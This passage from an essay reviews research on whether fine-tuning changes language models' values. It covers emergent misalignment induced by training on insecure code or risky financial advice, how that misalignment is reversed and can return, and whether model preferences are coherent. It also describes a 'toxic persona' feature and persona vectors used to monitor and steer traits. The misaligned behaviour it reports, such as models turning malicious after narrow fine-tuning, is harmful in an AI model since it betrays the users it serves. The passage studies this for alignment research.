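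It is less clear how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples, which might suggest that the original values were still intact. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *An Emergent Mirage* by training an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and 40 safe examples initially removed most of it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

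Rao and colleagues also found no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with a complete change of values, since a malicious assistant would presumably be more willing to help with harm. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on favourable stories about AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

### Do the preferences fit together?

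All these experiments look for changes in values, but it is not obvious that a model has stable values to begin with. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models do. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which each model preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted

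P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

One of their tests is close to a test of Jeffrey's theory. They compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average of its utilities for particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was. The two figures were closer in larger models, as one would expect if the models had something like credences and desirabilities that obeyed Jeffrey's averaging formula.

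Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values directly by fine-tuning a small version of Llama to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it named its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so the new preferences guided its answers almost as often as the old ones had. To show that its values had changed separately from its beliefs, one would also have to check that its factual beliefs had stayed the same.

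Critics doubt that the preferences are so orderly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that some of the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not hold when a model could answer that it was indifferent. In their own surveys, trivial changes of format, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

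Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined cycles in the choices of seven open models. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The researchers showed that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles. A mixture of several consistent rankings, any one of which might govern a given choice, often fitted the data better. Explaining these moral choices took the equivalent of about five rankings for one model and only one for another.

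The same problem affected factual judgments, since it also took about five rankings to explain one model's answers about which of two American cities was larger. Such a model lacks stable beliefs as well as stable values. Fine-tuning might change how often each ranking determines a choice without changing the rankings themselves, and an observer who saw only the average of the model's choices would think its values had changed.

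*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a related inconsistency when six models estimated how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce a model's estimates, though these concerned someone else's preferences. Inconsistency may shrink as models improve. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), a study of 29 models, suggests that models that reason more may have more coherent attitudes to risk.

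Even coherent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the stakes preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since a direct appeal to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

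This result limits what a change in a model's stated preferences can show. If the original preferences did not motivate its work, new ones may not either. But the models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes could sometimes affect their work.

### Holding a trait in place

The most direct evidence for separation comes from studying models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activity into about two million features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. One direction, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

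Developers can also use such directions during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, directions that researchers extract automatically from a verbal description of a trait. Developers can monitor the trait by measuring activity along its vector, and they can add the vector while fine-tuning the model. Adding it shifts the model's activity toward the trait, so the weights don't need to change to produce the trait, and it should be weaker once developers stop adding the vector. In principle, a model could learn a text's content without taking on its author's character.

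This is closer to insulation than anything else in these experiments, but it protects only the traits that someone thought to describe. A single direction may also encode both knowledge about toxic people and a disposition to behave like them, because a model needs to represent such people to predict what they would write.

### Where the theorems apply

Lewis's proofs concern an agent who conditionalizes and keeps her basic values. Gradient descent changes a model's weights in whatever way makes the training text more probable, and it does not guarantee that the model will do either. The proofs therefore do not show that a trained model's preferences must diverge from its judgments about what is good. Jeffrey's theory also does not guarantee that the model's values will survive learning, because that depends on the update rule.

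A model's preferences can change considerably even when its weights are frozen and a new fact only appears in its prompt, though this case might seem closer to the agent in the theorems. Chua and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences more than fine-tuning did.

Bolker's theorem requires a complete ranking without cycles. If a model's choices contain cycles that noise cannot explain, no single pair of credences and desirabilities fits them, so the question of whether the pair is unique does not arise. If a model comes close to satisfying the axioms, its preferences among propositions would leave the same ambiguity as the woman's preferences about the weather. Mazeika and colleagues also offered models gambles with stated odds, which could remove the ambiguity, but only if the models believed those odds. Armstrong and Mindermann's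 result about inferring values from behaviour applies to incoherent models too, because it does not depend on the agent being rational.
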